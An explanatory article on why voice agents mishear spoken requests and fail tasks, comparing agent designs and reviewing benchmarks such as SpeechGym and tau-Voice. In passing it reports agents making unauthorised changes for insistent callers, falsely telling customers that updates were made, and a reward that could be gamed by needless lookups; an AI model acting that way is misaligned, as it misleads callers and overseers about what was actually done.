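# How voice agents mishear: from speech recognition errors to misread intent and failed tasks

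## What happens between a spoken request and a voice agent's action?

A voice agent is software that holds a spoken conversation with a person and carries out tasks for them, such as rebooking a flight, making an appointment or ordering a delivery. People talk to these agents through phone apps, websites and ordinary phone calls. More than 150 million people a week talk to ChatGPT through features such as Voice and Dictation, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026). Dictation only turns speech into text, so presumably fewer people hold spoken conversations with it.

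A voice agent receives a request as sound and acts on it by sending a command to other software. Current systems turn sound into commands through three main designs, which leave different amounts of written text for anyone trying to find out why an agent did the wrong thing. The request "Please send a package to fifteen Oak Street" can illustrate the difference. *Voice Agents Under Acoustic Stress* (Ivry, Chang and colleagues, 2026) builds its account of noisy conditions around this request. In its example, noise obscures the number, and the agent mistakes "fifteen" for "fifty".

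The caller's *intent* is what the caller wants done, which here is to have a parcel delivered to number 15. The same intent can be expressed in different words, such as "Can you get this over to number fifteen on Oak Street?" A *key entity* is a detail the task depends on, such as a name, a date, an amount, a confirmation code or, in this case, a street number. OpenAI's *Realtime transcription* advises developers to keep checking names, numbers, dates and medication names by hand, even after giving the software a list of words to expect.

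### The request in a cascade

A cascade is a chain of separate programs, each of which passes its output to the next. The parcel request goes through it like this:

1. A speech recogniser (ASR, for automatic speech recognition) turns the recording into written words. A turn detector, inside the recogniser or beside it, estimates when the caller has finished speaking.
2. A text language model receives the transcript, together with its instructions and a list of the tools it may use, and works out what the caller wants.
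3. The language model writes a *tool call*, a structured command with arguments, by which an agent reads or changes an outside system. Here it might be `create_order(street_number="15", street="Oak Street")`.
4. The delivery company's software runs the command and returns a result, such as an order number.
5. The language model writes a reply, and a speech synthesiser (TTS, for text-to-speech) turns the reply into audio.

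Every handover in this chain is text that an engineer can store and check to find which stage made a mistake. If a user says "fifteen" and the transcript reads "fifty", the recogniser made the mistake, but if the transcript is correct and the tool call contains 50, the language model did. Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026) count this as the design's main attraction in *Voice Agents*, their survey of such systems. They also list its drawbacks: delay adds up from stage to stage, errors pass down the chain, and the transcript omits tone of voice and overlapping speech. The language model in a cascade receives only the transcript, so once the recogniser has written "fifty", the model can recover the right number only from context or by asking.

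### The request in a model that takes in audio

A speech-language model works without a recogniser's transcript. An encoder converts the sound into numerical representations, and the language model works on those directly. Some systems pair such a model with an ordinary synthesiser, which Bogavelli, Gauthier Melançon and colleagues (2026) call a hybrid in *EVA-Bench*, a framework for testing voice agents. The first text an engineer can read is whatever the model writes, which for the parcel request may well be the tool call. If the tool call gives the street number as 50, the engineer cannot tell from the log whether the model misheard the number as "fifty" or heard it correctly and then wrote the wrong figure. In a hybrid, the spoken reply still exists as text before the synthesiser reads it out.

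A speech-to-speech model also produces its reply as audio. Bogavelli and colleagues found no separable text for the input or output of these systems, so they had to transcribe the agent's audio afterwards to score what it said. The tool call is still text, because the ordering software needs written arguments.

Speech-to-speech models differ in how much they rely on text internally. *Building Enterprise Realtime Voice Agents from Scratch* (2026), a technical tutorial, distinguishes models that work in speech tokens, which are small units of sound, from text language models with a speech encoder and decoder attached. Its example of the first kind is Moshi, an open model that can listen and speak at once. Xu and colleagues note that Moshi also generates an internal stream of text alongside its audio. Engineers can inspect this text, but it doesn't show every step between the request and the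 action.

Many speech-to-speech services also display a transcript of what the user said, but it may not match what the model took in. In OpenAI's service, according to the *Realtime* reference, a separate recogniser produces the transcript while the speech model answers, and the text may arrive before or after the reply. OpenAI tells developers to treat it as "a rough guide". On Google's forum, a developer described saying "My wifi doesn't work" to the *Gemini Live API*, Google's equivalent service. The transcript read "My wife isn't well", but the model answered the question about the wifi. The reverse is also possible, where the transcript correctly shows "fifteen" but the model acts on "fifty".

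| Design | Text of the request | Text of the tool call | Text of the reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cascade | Yes, and the language model worked from it | Yes | Yes, before synthesis |
| Speech-language model with a synthesiser | None that the model used; perhaps a side transcript | Yes | Yes, before synthesis |
| Speech-to-speech model | None that the model used; perhaps a side transcript | Yes | Usually none separate from the audio |

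Direct access to the sound may help a model recognize "fifteen", but whether anyone can inspect what the model heard is a separate question.

### What companies sell in late 2026

ChatGPT's voice feature originally used a cascade of three models. Its successor, Advanced Voice Mode, handled audio in a single model but waited for the user to stop before it answered. GPT‑Live, which OpenAI released in July 2026, is *full-duplex*, meaning that it can listen and speak at the same time, and it passes harder work to a text model in the background. OpenAI made the model available to outside developers in September, with support for telephone calls (*Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API*). OpenAI's *Voice agents* guide lists three options for developers: a chained pipeline, a single speech-to-speech model and GPT‑Live. OpenAI suggests the chained pipeline for those who want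 to inspect or change the text between stages.

A voice agent that takes in audio directly can still depend on a transcript when it hands work to a background model. In one of GPT‑Live's two modes, the signal that a task needs doing does not include the task itself, so the developer's application has to reconstruct the request from the running transcript. OpenAI warns that this transcript may contain mistakes. The ordering software can therefore receive a parcel request based on an inaccurate transcript, even though the request was originally given to the model as audio.

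Phone agents that answer company customer lines have mostly been cascades. *Building Enterprise Realtime Voice Agents from Scratch*, a tutorial from March 2026, classes all production voice agents as cascades, including the platforms Vapi and Retell, but that was probably too sweeping even then. Product labels are not much help in telling the designs apart. ElevenLabs, a speech technology company, markets its Eleven Realtime models for phone, web and WhatsApp as speech-to-speech because the customer gets audio in and audio out, but Kim (2026) explains in *Introducing Eleven Realtime* that they are cascades inside. Kim also argues that having text at every step lets a developer tell a misheard word from a wrong decision. ElevenLabs has an interest in saying so, but Xu and colleagues make much the same point about cascades in general.

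A newer group, omni-modal models, handles text, sound and images in one system. Xu and colleagues cite Xiaomi's MiMo family and Alibaba's Qwen3.5-Omni, which has built-in interfaces for web search and tool calls. They caution that the developers' documents describe what the models can do, but are not independent evidence that an action in an outside system took place and had the right result.

### Counting wrong words and counting wrong parcels

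Engineers usually grade a speech recogniser by its word error rate (WER). They line up the transcript with the words the speaker actually said and count three kinds of mistake: substitutions (S), where one word replaces another; deletions (D), where a spoken word is missing; and insertions (I), where the transcript has a word that nobody said. With N for the number of words actually spoken,

WER = (S + D + I) / N

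Suppose a user says "Please send a package to fifteen Oak Street" and the recogniser transcribes "fifteen" as "fifty" but gets everything else right. One of the eight words is wrong, so the word error rate is 1/8, or 12.5%, and the package goes to the wrong house. If the recogniser had instead dropped only "please", the word error rate would also be 12.5%, but the package would go to the right house.

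*Task completion* instead measures the outcome, as the share of tasks that end in the correct final state on a single attempt. Researchers often write it as pass@1. For the parcel, the correct final state is one active order for 15 Oak Street. Bogavelli and colleagues check this automatically by comparing a digital fingerprint of the database after the conversation with that of the expected database. Any wrong, missing or extra change fails the task. Checking the database is more reliable than checking the tool call alone, because a delivery service can reject a well-formed command.

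Ivry and colleagues propose a stricter rule, under which an attempt fails if the agent takes a forbidden action on the way, even if the caller ends up with what they asked for. For example, an attempt fails if the agent orders a delivery to number 50, the caller objects, and the agent cancels the order and places the right one. The agent also fails if silence replaces the number in the recording and it fills in 15 without asking, even if 15 is correct. The stricter rule seems better where a wrong action cannot be undone, but a check of the final state is much easier to run on thousands of conversations.

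Tests on that scale would tire human callers, so researchers use a *user simulator*, a program that plays the caller. In the parcel test, the simulator would be given the number 15, speak the request in a synthetic voice, and supply the number if the agent asked for it. Simulators also make mistakes. The one in EVA-Bench is itself a cascade of a recogniser, a language model and a synthesiser, and EVA-Bench automatically checks each conversation before scoring the agent. Across four of the systems it tested, EVA-Bench discarded and reran 12% of the conversations because of simulator errors. Nearly all were discarded because the simulated caller strayed from its assigned behaviour, and few because of garbled speech.

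### Hearing, reasoning and speaking

A voice agent can fail a caller in hearing, reasoning or speaking. It mishears when it takes "fifteen" for "fifty". It reasons badly when it has the right words but acts on them wrongly, for instance by booking a collection from 15 Oak Street instead of a delivery to it. It misspeaks when it correctly records the address as number 15 but says "fifty" to the caller. *Which Evaluation for Which Model?* (de Seyssel and Dhekane, 2025) makes similar distinctions when sorting existing tests of speech models. It separates tests of linguistic content, such as transcription, from tests of understanding and reasoning, and lists speech generation as a separate ability that some models lack.

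A cascade largely splits these jobs between a recogniser for hearing, a language model for reasoning and a synthesiser for speaking, while a speech-to-speech model does all three. The jobs also affect one another, since good reasoning can make up for poor hearing. In Ivry and colleagues' example, an agent that is unsure of the number asks for it before placing the order, which adds one turn for the caller but prevents a failed delivery.

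Callers are poorly placed to catch these errors. Someone who types "50" instead of "15" can see the mistake on the screen before sending it. A caller can't see what the agent heard, and "Your package is on its way" sounds the same even if the driver is heading to the wrong house. Reading the full address back gives the caller a chance to notice, but they must still tell apart the same two similar words, now spoken by a synthetic voice over a phone line. When the detail originates with the agent, even careful listening doesn't help. Bogavelli and colleagues point out that a caller who is given a wrong confirmation code cannot tell from context that it is wrong. An on-screen transcript would help if it showed what the model acted on, but in a speech-to-speech system it may not. For an assistant that books appointments, OpenAI advises developers to listen to the spoken confirmation and also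 check which appointment the system saved, but the caller can only listen to the confirmation.

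## How does one misheard word become a failed task?

A misheard word can make a task fail when it changes a key entity, such as the street number in the parcel request, and the agent acts on the wrong value. The most direct evidence of how this happens comes from SpeechGym, an August 2026 experiment in which the same model attempted the same customer-service tasks in writing and aloud. SpeechGym mainly concerns misheard words, but an agent can also get a request wrong after hearing every word correctly.

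### The wrong word, the wrong speaker or the wrong moment

Ivry and colleagues divide the effects of bad sound into errors of content, source and timing. In a content error, the agent gets the words wrong, such as hearing "fifty Oak Street" when the caller said "fifteen Oak Street". Content errors also include words that nobody spoke, which speech recognisers sometimes produce when a recording breaks off early. In a timing error, the agent acts too soon. For example, a caller says "fifty, sorry, fifteen", and the agent places the order after "fifty", so the order is wrong even if the agent then hears the correction perfectly.

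In a source error, the agent hears the words correctly but attributes them to the wrong person. If the caller says "fifteen" and someone else in the room says "fifty", the agent may treat the second number as the caller's own correction. Lee, Song and colleagues (2026) tested speech models on such interruptions in *Still Between Us?*. In one example, a user asks which company developed the Xbox, and a bystander says to ask about the PlayStation instead. Kimi-Audio, an open speech-language model, named only the PlayStation's maker. In another, the user asks who developed the game "Uncharted", and the bystander says to check first whether it is exclusive to Sony. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Omni replied with the developer of a game called "You Gotta check if it's a Sony Exclusive first".

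The main test has 2,000 clips in which a second synthetic voice interrupts the first. The researchers decided that a model should use the interruption if it helps with the user's request and ignore it otherwise. Five existing models followed this rule in only 19% to 24% of clips. The researchers hadn't told the models the rule, so the low scores may partly reflect a different way of handling interruptions. But two other results suggest that the models mostly failed to detect the second voice. ChatGPT-4o-audio gave nearly the same answers when a single voice spoke the whole clip, with a word-overlap score of 0.93 out of 1. Qwen2.5-Omni's score rose only from 24% to 37% when the researchers told it that several people were in the room and whether to use or ignore the second speaker.

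Training worked much better than instructions. A version of Qwen2.5-Omni trained only on interruptions scored 82% on two-voice clips, but it also treated 86% of similarly worded single-voice clips as interruptions, because it had learned to detect the wording of an interruption instead of the change of voice. Lee and colleagues then added ordinary one-person requests to the training data, along with clips in which one speaker said exactly what two speakers had said elsewhere, so that the model could tell them apart only by sound. False alarms fell to 16%, while the score on two-voice clips held at 83%. On 100 recordings of real people, the trained model scored 60%, up from 17% before training.

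The models in this study are old by the standards of late 2026, and newer ones may do better. Lee and colleagues also scored written answers, not tool calls. They warn that a bystander could trigger a payment or a deletion, but they did not measure how often that happens.

### From a misheard value to a dead loop

The step from a wrong word to a wrong command is easiest to isolate using text alone. In *When Does an ASR Error Matter?*, Wang, Su and Xiong (2026) changed one word at a time in 210 written requests to imitate recognition errors, then checked the tool calls that a small text model produced. Changing a function word, such as "the" to "a", lowered accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, while changing a name lowered it by 17.1 points and changing a number by 21.9. In nearly half of the calls that an edit spoiled, the model still chose the right tool but gave it a wrong value. The drop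 for numbers is oddly small, since a changed number should spoil almost every call that uses it, and Wang and colleagues do not explain why so many calls were still correct.

In *SpeechGym*, Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) followed the error through whole conversations. They started from τ²-bench, a set of text tasks in which an agent serves fictional airline, retail and telecom customers, for example by exchanging an item or changing a flight. They added a banking domain, which involves long account numbers and amounts. The tasks, tools and scoring were the same in the text and speech versions, and only the channel between caller and agent changed.

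Two copies of Qwen3-Omni, an open speech-to-speech model with 30 billion parameters, played the caller and the agent. The caller worked from a description of the customer's goal and what the customer knows. Tool calls and their results stayed in text even in the spoken version, so bad audio could not corrupt commands being sent to the database. The agent had 50 steps to finish. An attempt succeeded only if it met all the task's conditions, such as leaving the database in the correct final state and telling the caller any necessary information.

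The researchers then went through the attempts and recorded the share that showed each kind of failure.

| Failure | In speech | In text |
|---|---|---|
| Misheard value, such as a name, ID or digit | 32% | 2% |
| Tool errors | 42% | 26% |
| Dead loop: the agent keeps retrying a failed call | 29% | 18% |

Fan and colleagues interpret the three rows as stages of one process. In an invented example, a customer calls a shop whose rules require the agent to identify her before doing anything with an order. She gives her name and the zip code 76165.

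1. The agent mishears one digit and takes the zip code as 76155.
2. It chooses the right tool, a customer lookup, and puts the wrong zip code in the right place.
3. The database holds no customer with that name and zip code, so the lookup returns an error.
4. The agent sends the same lookup again, with the same zip code, instead of asking the customer to repeat it.
5. The repeats use up the 50 steps. The attempt scores zero, and the agent has never reached the order the customer called about.

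The agent's plan was sound throughout, but a single wrong digit made the task fail. The final score doesn't show this, because the agent would also have scored zero if it had misunderstood the whole request.

The table supports this account, but not completely. Fan and colleagues give a separate rate for each failure, not the share of attempts that went through the whole sequence, and they do not say how many attempts they examined. Even with text input, when almost no values were misheard, the model produced tool errors in 26% of attempts and dead loops in 18%. Speech added 16 and 11 percentage points respectively. Mishearing is a good explanation for much of that increase, but probably not for the errors and loops that also occurred with text.

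Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires*, found that small text models readily repeat a command that has just failed. When a command fails, the surrounding software usually adds the command and the error message to the text the model reads next. In Gumaan's tests, where models chose among four candidate commands, this addition raised the probability of choosing the failed one from 0.06 to 0.54. Most of the rise came from having the command's exact text there to copy, regardless of what the message said about it. Telling the models not to repeat the command did not help, but replacing its text with a description of the failure removed about three quarters of the effect.

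Gumaan's largest model had 1.7 billion parameters, and the copying weakened as models grew, so copying may account for only some of the loops in a model with 30 billion parameters. A voice agent can also get stuck simply because it has no better value to try unless it asks the caller again.

The sequence also depends on the database rejecting the wrong value. A zip code in a customer lookup has to match an existing record, so a misheard one usually causes an error. The street number in a parcel request is new information, so the delivery company's records may contain nothing that conflicts with 50 Oak Street. The order then goes through on the first attempt, with no error message. SpeechGym's final check would still fail the attempt, but the agent would see no sign of the mistake during the call. This is arguably worse for a real caller than a dead loop, which the caller would at least notice.

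### Giving in to an insistent caller

The second failure that Fan and colleagues describe can happen without any mishearing. A caller keeps demanding a change that the agent has no authority to make. The agent makes the change and ends the conversation as though it had solved the problem. If the agent should have refused or handed the caller to a person, the altered database fails the final check.

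Fan and colleagues suggest that an emotional voice puts more pressure on the model than a transcript of the same words. That is plausible, since a transcript leaves out tone. But they give no matched figure for text for this failure, so their evidence can't show whether the model would have complied just as often with a typed demand.

### Training as a test of the diagnosis

Fan and colleagues next trained the agent on spoken conversations, which partly tested their diagnosis. If misheard values, dead loops and unauthorised changes keep the model from finishing tasks, training that discourages them should make them rarer and raise the success rate.

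The SpeechGym researchers trained the voice agent with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks, receives a score for each attempt and shifts towards the behaviour that scored well. Outside researchers cannot do this with a closed commercial voice service because they have no access to the model's parameters, so SpeechGym runs both the caller and the agent on the researchers' own machines. Only the agent learns during training.

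The training method, GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), compares several attempts at the same task. Fan and colleagues used groups of four. With r for the score of one attempt, and μ and σ for the mean and standard deviation of the group's scores, each attempt receives an advantage:

advantage = (r − μ) / (σ + ε)

Here ε is a very small number that prevents division by zero. Training makes the behaviour in attempts with a positive advantage more likely, and the behaviour in attempts with a negative advantage less likely.

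An outcome-only reward gives 1 for a completed task and 0 for a failed one. The untrained agent failed most spoken tasks, so all four attempts in a group often scored 0. Each score then equals the group's mean, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from four long conversations. With this reward, only 16% of groups gave the model anything to learn from.

Fan and colleagues therefore added 0.1 for each tool call that ran successfully and subtracted 0.1 for each that failed, while still counting the outcome at the end. In their example, four failed attempts might now score 0.30, −0.10, 0.20 and 0.10. The mean is 0.125 and the standard deviation about 0.148, so if each score stood for a whole conversation, the advantages would be roughly 1.2, −1.5, 0.5 and −0.2. The actual calculation works turn by turn and slightly discounts later rewards. Although all four attempts failed,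 the first agent got further than the second, and training can now favour what the first agent did. With the per-turn reward, 99.6% of groups provided a training signal.

That figure measures how often the model had something to learn from, not whether it learned the right thing. The per-turn reward favours calls that run, even if they are incorrect. A parcel order to 50 Oak Street would run and earn 0.1 like any other successful call, and only the outcome score would count against it. An agent could also collect small rewards by making unnecessary lookups.

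### What improved after training

Fan and colleagues then tested the agent, without further training, on τ-Voice, a separate benchmark of spoken customer-service calls. Sierra, a company that makes customer-service agents, built the benchmark with a Princeton researcher. Its simulated caller uses different software and voices, over telephone-quality audio. Overall, task completion rose from 24% to 53%. It rose from 24% to 62% on airline tasks, 45% to 73% on retail tasks, and 4% to 24% on telecom tasks.

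The researchers also compared how the agent behaved in these conversations before and after training.

| Result on τ-Voice | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 24% | 53% |
| Wrong or unauthorised changes | 23% | 10% |
| Dead loops | 14% | 5% |
| Recovery after mishearing | 42% | 62% |
| Average tokens per task | 51,195 | 48,398 |

Wrong changes and dead loops became rarer, as expected from the diagnosis. The agent is unlikely to have learned to make needless lookups or to keep trying until something worked, judging by the last row, which counts the units of text and audio the model processed.

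Fan and colleagues report the 32% rate at which the untrained agent in SpeechGym misheard a value, but no equivalent rate after training. Their results therefore show that the agent became better at recovering from mishearing, but not whether it heard any better. The training adjusted the part of the model that both takes in the audio and decides what to do, so it could have improved either ability or both. Running the trained agent on typed versions of the tasks would help distinguish these possibilities, because if its score rose as much there, most of the gain would have little to do with hearing. Fan and colleagues do not report such a run.

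The agent's recoveries suggest that much of the improvement came from how it handled calls. After training, it asked callers to spell out names, retried lookups with corrected spellings, and switched to a different kind of lookup when the first failed. Fan and colleagues say nobody designed these strategies, since the reward does not specify spelling or lookups. But the benchmark's standard instructions, printed in *τ-Voice* (Ray, Dhandhania and colleagues, 2026), tell agents to have customers spell things letter by letter, especially after a failed identification. The retail rules also let the agent find a customer either by email or by name and zip code. If the SpeechGym agent received these instructions, it may have learned to follow advice it already had, which would be a smaller discovery but still useful to callers.

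Even the trained agent failed to recover in more than a third of cases. *τ-Elicitation* (Ray and Barres, 2026) also found that voice agents corrected only 24% to 37% of the wrong values they went back to verify.

Training and testing also used the same tasks. Fan and colleagues argue that the agent could not have succeeded by memorisation, because each conversation unfolds differently and the caller reveals details only when asked. This reasonably addresses the worry about memorised dialogue, but the agent may still have become familiar with the customers, products and rules in the τ²-bench databases. An agent that has met a surname many times in training will presumably recognise it more easily over a poor phone line. A test with new customers and tasks would separate this familiarity from a general skill.

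The original comparison between speech and text is also limited because the same model played both caller and agent, so the 32% rate describes how well one copy of Qwen3-Omni understood another. If the caller's copy slurred a digit, the agent could write down the wrong value without having misheard anything. The rate might be higher with human callers, whose speech is less clean, or lower with a better speaker. This is less of a concern for the training results, because a different system speaks the caller's lines in τ-Voice, but those callers are synthetic too.

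### Was hearing the main problem?

Fan and colleagues conclude that the main failures speech introduces are "perceptual rather than reasoning deficits". The contrast between 32% and 2% is strong evidence that this model misheard far more values than it miscopied, but weaker evidence about why voice agents in general fail their tasks.

Ray and colleagues studied failed calls by commercial voice agents from OpenAI, Google and xAI. They chose tasks that text models had completed but most of the voice agents failed even with clean audio, and had two people label the first critical error in each of 43 failed calls. The agent made a logical error in 13 calls and a transcription error in 10. In another six it made something up, such as telling a customer that it had updated an address when it had made no tool call. In the remaining calls the agent stopped responding or ran out of time, or the simulated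 caller was at fault. But the most common obstacle was identifying the customer, because agents got names and email addresses wrong even when callers spelled them out. The rest of the task depends on that identification, so mishearing can block more of a task than its share of errors suggests.

Progress on the benchmark also suggests that completing tasks depends on more than hearing. Fan and colleagues report that training moved their model from last place to second among the systems listed on τ-Voice, behind xAI's Grok. They used the providers' reported scores for the other systems instead of rerunning the tests, so the ranking is only a rough guide. Sierra's *τ-voice* progress report puts the best score at 67% in April 2026, up from 30% the previous August. The largest single jump, 29 percentage points, came from a Grok voice model with added reasoning. In September, *Qwen-Audio-3.1-Realtime*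 (2026) reported 82% on an adapted version in which the caller and agent take turns and the agent answers in text, but it notes that this result is not directly comparable with official scores.

Reasoning errors and mishearing are hard to separate, so the Grok result doesn't establish that reasoning was the main bottleneck. An agent that reasons better can notice that a failed lookup probably means it misheard a name, and ask for the spelling. Ray and colleagues' categories also mix the two, because they count failing to ask for a spelling as a logical error, even though the agent would have had less need to ask if it had heard the name correctly.

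## How much success is lost when a task is spoken instead of typed?

*A Robust System for Natural Spoken Dialogue* (Allen, Miller and colleagues, 1996) reported on 16 students who planned train routes with a computer's help, sometimes by voice and sometimes at a keyboard. The students missed the goal in seven of the 44 spoken tasks, or about 16%, and in none of the 36 typed ones. The speech recogniser had a word error rate of about 30%, against 5% for the students' typing. Speech was still quicker, taking 68% of the time that typing took, and 12 of the students chose it for their last task, when they could use either.

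In four of the seven failures, the system mistook a student's rejection of a route for acceptance. It then treated attempts to improve the route as extensions to it, and the train overshot its destination. The original error can be as small as the recogniser transcribing "No" as "now", as happens in a sample dialogue in the paper. In the other three, the students misunderstood what the system had done and stopped because they thought they had finished.

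### The same customer-service tasks in text and speech

τ-Voice, the March 2026 benchmark on which Fan and colleagues tested their trained agent, allows a larger comparison with modern systems. Ray and colleagues took its 278 tasks from τ²-bench, so agents can attempt the same problems in writing or aloud. There are 114 for a retailer, 114 for a telecom company and 50 for an airline. Scoring is all or nothing: an agent that handles three of a customer's four requests scores zero.

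A text model, GPT-4.1, writes the simulated caller's lines. The software passes audio between caller and agent in slices of a fifth of a second, so they can talk over each other. Ray and colleagues used two conditions. In the "clean" condition, callers have American accents and never interrupt, and the audio has telephone compression but no background noise. The "realistic" condition adds a wider range of accents, street or indoor noise, brief dropouts, coughs, interruptions and remarks meant for someone else in the room.

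OpenAI, Google and xAI released the three voice systems between December 2025 and February 2026. The table shows the share of tasks each system completed on a single attempt. The average weights the three domains equally.

| System | Retail | Airline | Telecom | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, text | 81% | 83% | 90% | 85% |
| GPT-4.1, text | 76% | 53% | 34% | 54% |
| xAI, clean speech | 48% | 46% | 58% | 51% |
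| OpenAI, clean speech | 71% | 48% | 28% | 49% |
| Google, clean speech | 45% | 28% | 20% | 31% |
| xAI, realistic speech | 39% | 36% | 40% | 38% |
| OpenAI, realistic speech | 45% | 40% | 21% | 35% |
| Google, realistic speech | 30% | 30% | 18% | 26% |

### How much of the gap is due to speech?

The gap between text and voice agents in these figures reflects a difference in models as well as the switch from text to speech. The usual headline, that voice agents keep only 30% to 45% of what text agents can do, compares voice systems in realistic conditions with GPT-5. GPT-5 is a reasoning model that works through a problem at length before it acts, while a voice agent has to answer within a second or two.

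GPT-4.1, which does not reason in this way, completed 54% of the tasks in text, only 3 percentage points more than xAI's system completed with clean speech. The two text models are 31 points apart, a difference unrelated to speech. On telecom tasks, xAI's system completed 58% by voice, compared with 34% for GPT-4.1 in text. In a summary for general readers, Ray and colleagues call the gap between text and voice "largely attributable to the voice modality itself", which seems too strong given their own results for GPT-4.1.

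The evidence of a real loss is better in retail, where Ray and colleagues ran everything twice. OpenAI's system, the best of the three there, averaged 67.5% with clean speech, against 76.3% for GPT-4.1 in text. A difference that large is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.032). But OpenAI's voice model is not GPT-4.1, so some of the 9-point gap may come from the difference between the models rather than from speech. Measuring the effect of speech alone would require giving each voice model the same tasks in writing, which Ray and colleagues did not do.

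Comparing clean with realistic speech does keep the model the same. Realistic speech lowered the success rate of Google's system by 5 points on average, and those of xAI's and OpenAI's by 12 to 14. The drops were larger in the repeated retail runs, at 13 points for Google and xAI and 25 for OpenAI. On difficult calls, the systems of early 2026 therefore failed somewhere between a sixth and a third of the tasks they could do on easy ones.

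### Accents, noise and interruptions

Ray and colleagues also added the difficulties to clean retail calls one at a time. The table shows the change in task completion, in percentage points.

| Added to clean calls | Google | OpenAI | xAI | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise and dropouts | −4 | −4 | −2 | −4 |
| Accents | −1 | −11 | −18 | −10 |
| Interruptions, coughs and asides | −11 | −14 | +4 | −7 |
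| Everything together | −15 | −26 | −10 | −17 |

Accents reduced success the most on average, but the effect varied widely between systems. xAI's system lost more than a third of its successes, while Google's was almost unaffected. A system that takes in audio directly can therefore avoid heavy losses with accented callers, and a company choosing a system for a varied public would learn little from the average.

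The smaller differences in the table deserve little weight. With 114 tasks attempted once each, a score near 50% has a standard error of almost 5 points, so chance could account for the whole effect of noise. xAI's system completed 30% of tasks with accents alone but 39% with accents, noise and interruptions together, even though adding difficulties should not raise the score. Ray and colleagues suggest that the factors interact, but chance seems a simpler explanation.

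It is also unclear how much of the accent effect comes from accent itself. The voices are synthetic, and Ray and colleagues call the accent results indicative, not definitive. Sierra keeps its official voices private. However, Artificial Analysis, an independent company that also runs τ-Voice, publishes voice descriptions adapted from Sierra's public version in its *Speech to Speech Benchmarking Methodology*. One caller has a strong Bengali accent but also speaks slowly and sounds far away. Another has a strong French accent and is hurried and slightly annoyed. If the official voices are similar, the accent condition also changes pace, mood and sound quality.

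Interruptions are harder to interpret, because an agent can handle them badly in several ways. In realistic conditions, xAI's agent spoke over the caller 84 times per 100 caller turns, compared with 21 for Google's and 14 for OpenAI's. Yet OpenAI's agent lost the most tasks to interruptions and asides, while xAI's lost none. OpenAI's agent ignored only 6% of the sounds it should have ignored, such as a cough, an "mm-hmm" or a word to somebody else. That may be why it lost so many tasks, since each needless reaction can derail a call, but Ray and colleagues did not test this. Google's agent left about a fifth of caller turns unanswered.

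### What went wrong in 91 failed calls

Ray and colleagues examined 91 failed calls. The 43 described earlier are on tasks that succeeded in text but failed with clean speech. The other 48 are on tasks that most of the voice systems completed with clean speech but failed in realistic conditions. Two people labelled the calls separately, agreed on 76 of the 91, and settled the rest by discussion.

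| First critical error | Lost between text and clean speech | Lost between clean and realistic speech |
|---|---|---|
| Agent: logic | 13 | 16 |
| Agent: transcription | 10 | 16 |
| Agent: made something up | 6 | 6 |
| Agent: unresponsive | 1 | 4 |
| Agent: ran out of time | 4 | 1 |
| Simulated caller at fault | 9 | 5 |
| Total | 43 | 48 |

Transcription errors tend to occur while the agent is still identifying the customer. Under the retailer's rules, the agent cannot look up an order, change an address or start a return until it has done so, even if the customer offers a user ID. To find an account by email address, the agent must get every character right. If it got each spelled character right 98% of the time and its errors were independent, it would get a 15-character address entirely right only 74% of the time (0.98 to the power of 15). In noisy calls, some agents stopped responding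 after several failed attempts.

An agent that gets past this step can still fail the task. Ray and colleagues print one retail call in full, in which a simulated customer called Mei Patel wants to exchange a 1,000-piece jigsaw for an easier one and correct her address. Before she has given any details, Google's agent looks up an email address it has invented. She can't remember her real one, so she spells out her name and zip code, and a minute into the call the agent finds her account. It hears that her house number should be 445, not 443, and corrects her profile. Then it tells her that it has also changed the address on a pending order, which it hasn't, and it never exchanges the jigsaw. The agent made only one of the four database changes the task needed, and none of the three missing changes was due to a misheard word.

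### Do these counts contradict SpeechGym?

Fan and colleagues concluded from SpeechGym that speech mainly adds perception failures, but the counts above suggest that logic errors are at least as common as transcription errors.

The two teams counted failures differently, but this probably doesn't explain their disagreement. Fan and colleagues counted every attempt with a misheard value, even if it also failed in other ways. Ray and colleagues gave each failed call a single label, based on its first critical error. Callers give their names and email addresses at the start, so this rule should favour transcription errors over logic errors later in the call. Ray and colleagues still found at least as many logic errors as transcription errors.

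Some of the 29 logic errors may have begun as hearing errors, because the definition of a logic error includes wrong arguments in a tool call as well as the failure to ask for a spelling. If an agent mishears "Patel", doesn't ask the caller to spell it and searches for the wrong name, it has made both a hearing error and a logic error, and the label depends on which one the listener considers critical.

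The choice of models probably matters as well. SpeechGym compared one model with itself, so the rise in misheard values has to come from the switch to speech. Ray and colleagues selected their first group of calls using tasks that GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.2 had completed in text. A voice model could fail those tasks because it reasons less well than these two, and it might have made the same logic errors in writing. Both findings could be right if speech mainly adds mishearing and the voice agents of early 2026 were also worse at reasoning than the text models they were compared with.

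This doesn't explain the 16 logic errors in the second group, since most of the voice systems had completed those tasks with clean speech. Noise and interruptions might make an agent lose track of a request. Some tasks are probably also in this group by chance, because an agent that completes a task once can easily fail it the next time.

### How newer voice agents score

Scores have risen a lot since then. In mid-November 2026, Artificial Analysis' *Speech to Speech AI Model & Provider Leaderboard* ranked Phonic 1 first on τ-Voice with 80%, followed by OpenAI's GPT‑Live‑1 with 75%, Grok Voice 3.0 with 72%, and an "Extended Thinking" version of Google's Gemini 3.8 Live with 69%. The best score is now close to the 85% that GPT-5 reached in text, but GPT-5 is an old model by late 2026, so this comparison is a poor measure of the current gap between text and voice.

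The list also includes two of the three original systems, OpenAI's at 39% and Google's at 23%. Ray and colleagues measured 35% and 26% in realistic conditions, so the two sets of runs roughly agree. They agree less well elsewhere. A Grok model scored 67% on Sierra's own leaderboard, and Artificial Analysis lists what seems to be the same model at 52%. *OpenAI Challenges Speech-to-Speech Leaders*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, supports the match by reporting an identical score on another test. Artificial Analysis has also adopted a second version of τ-Voice, with a different simulated caller and 50 tasks per domain, and warns against comparing scores across versions. The November list appears to use the first version.

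Several of the new results suggest that reasoning is a large part of the problem. GPT‑Live‑1 scored 75% with Astra at medium effort as its background text model and 59% with the cheaper Sol at low effort, though each figure comes from a single trial. The same voice model talks to the caller in both cases, so most of the difference presumably comes from the text model. Gemini 3.8 Live scored 30% without extended thinking, less than half its score with it.

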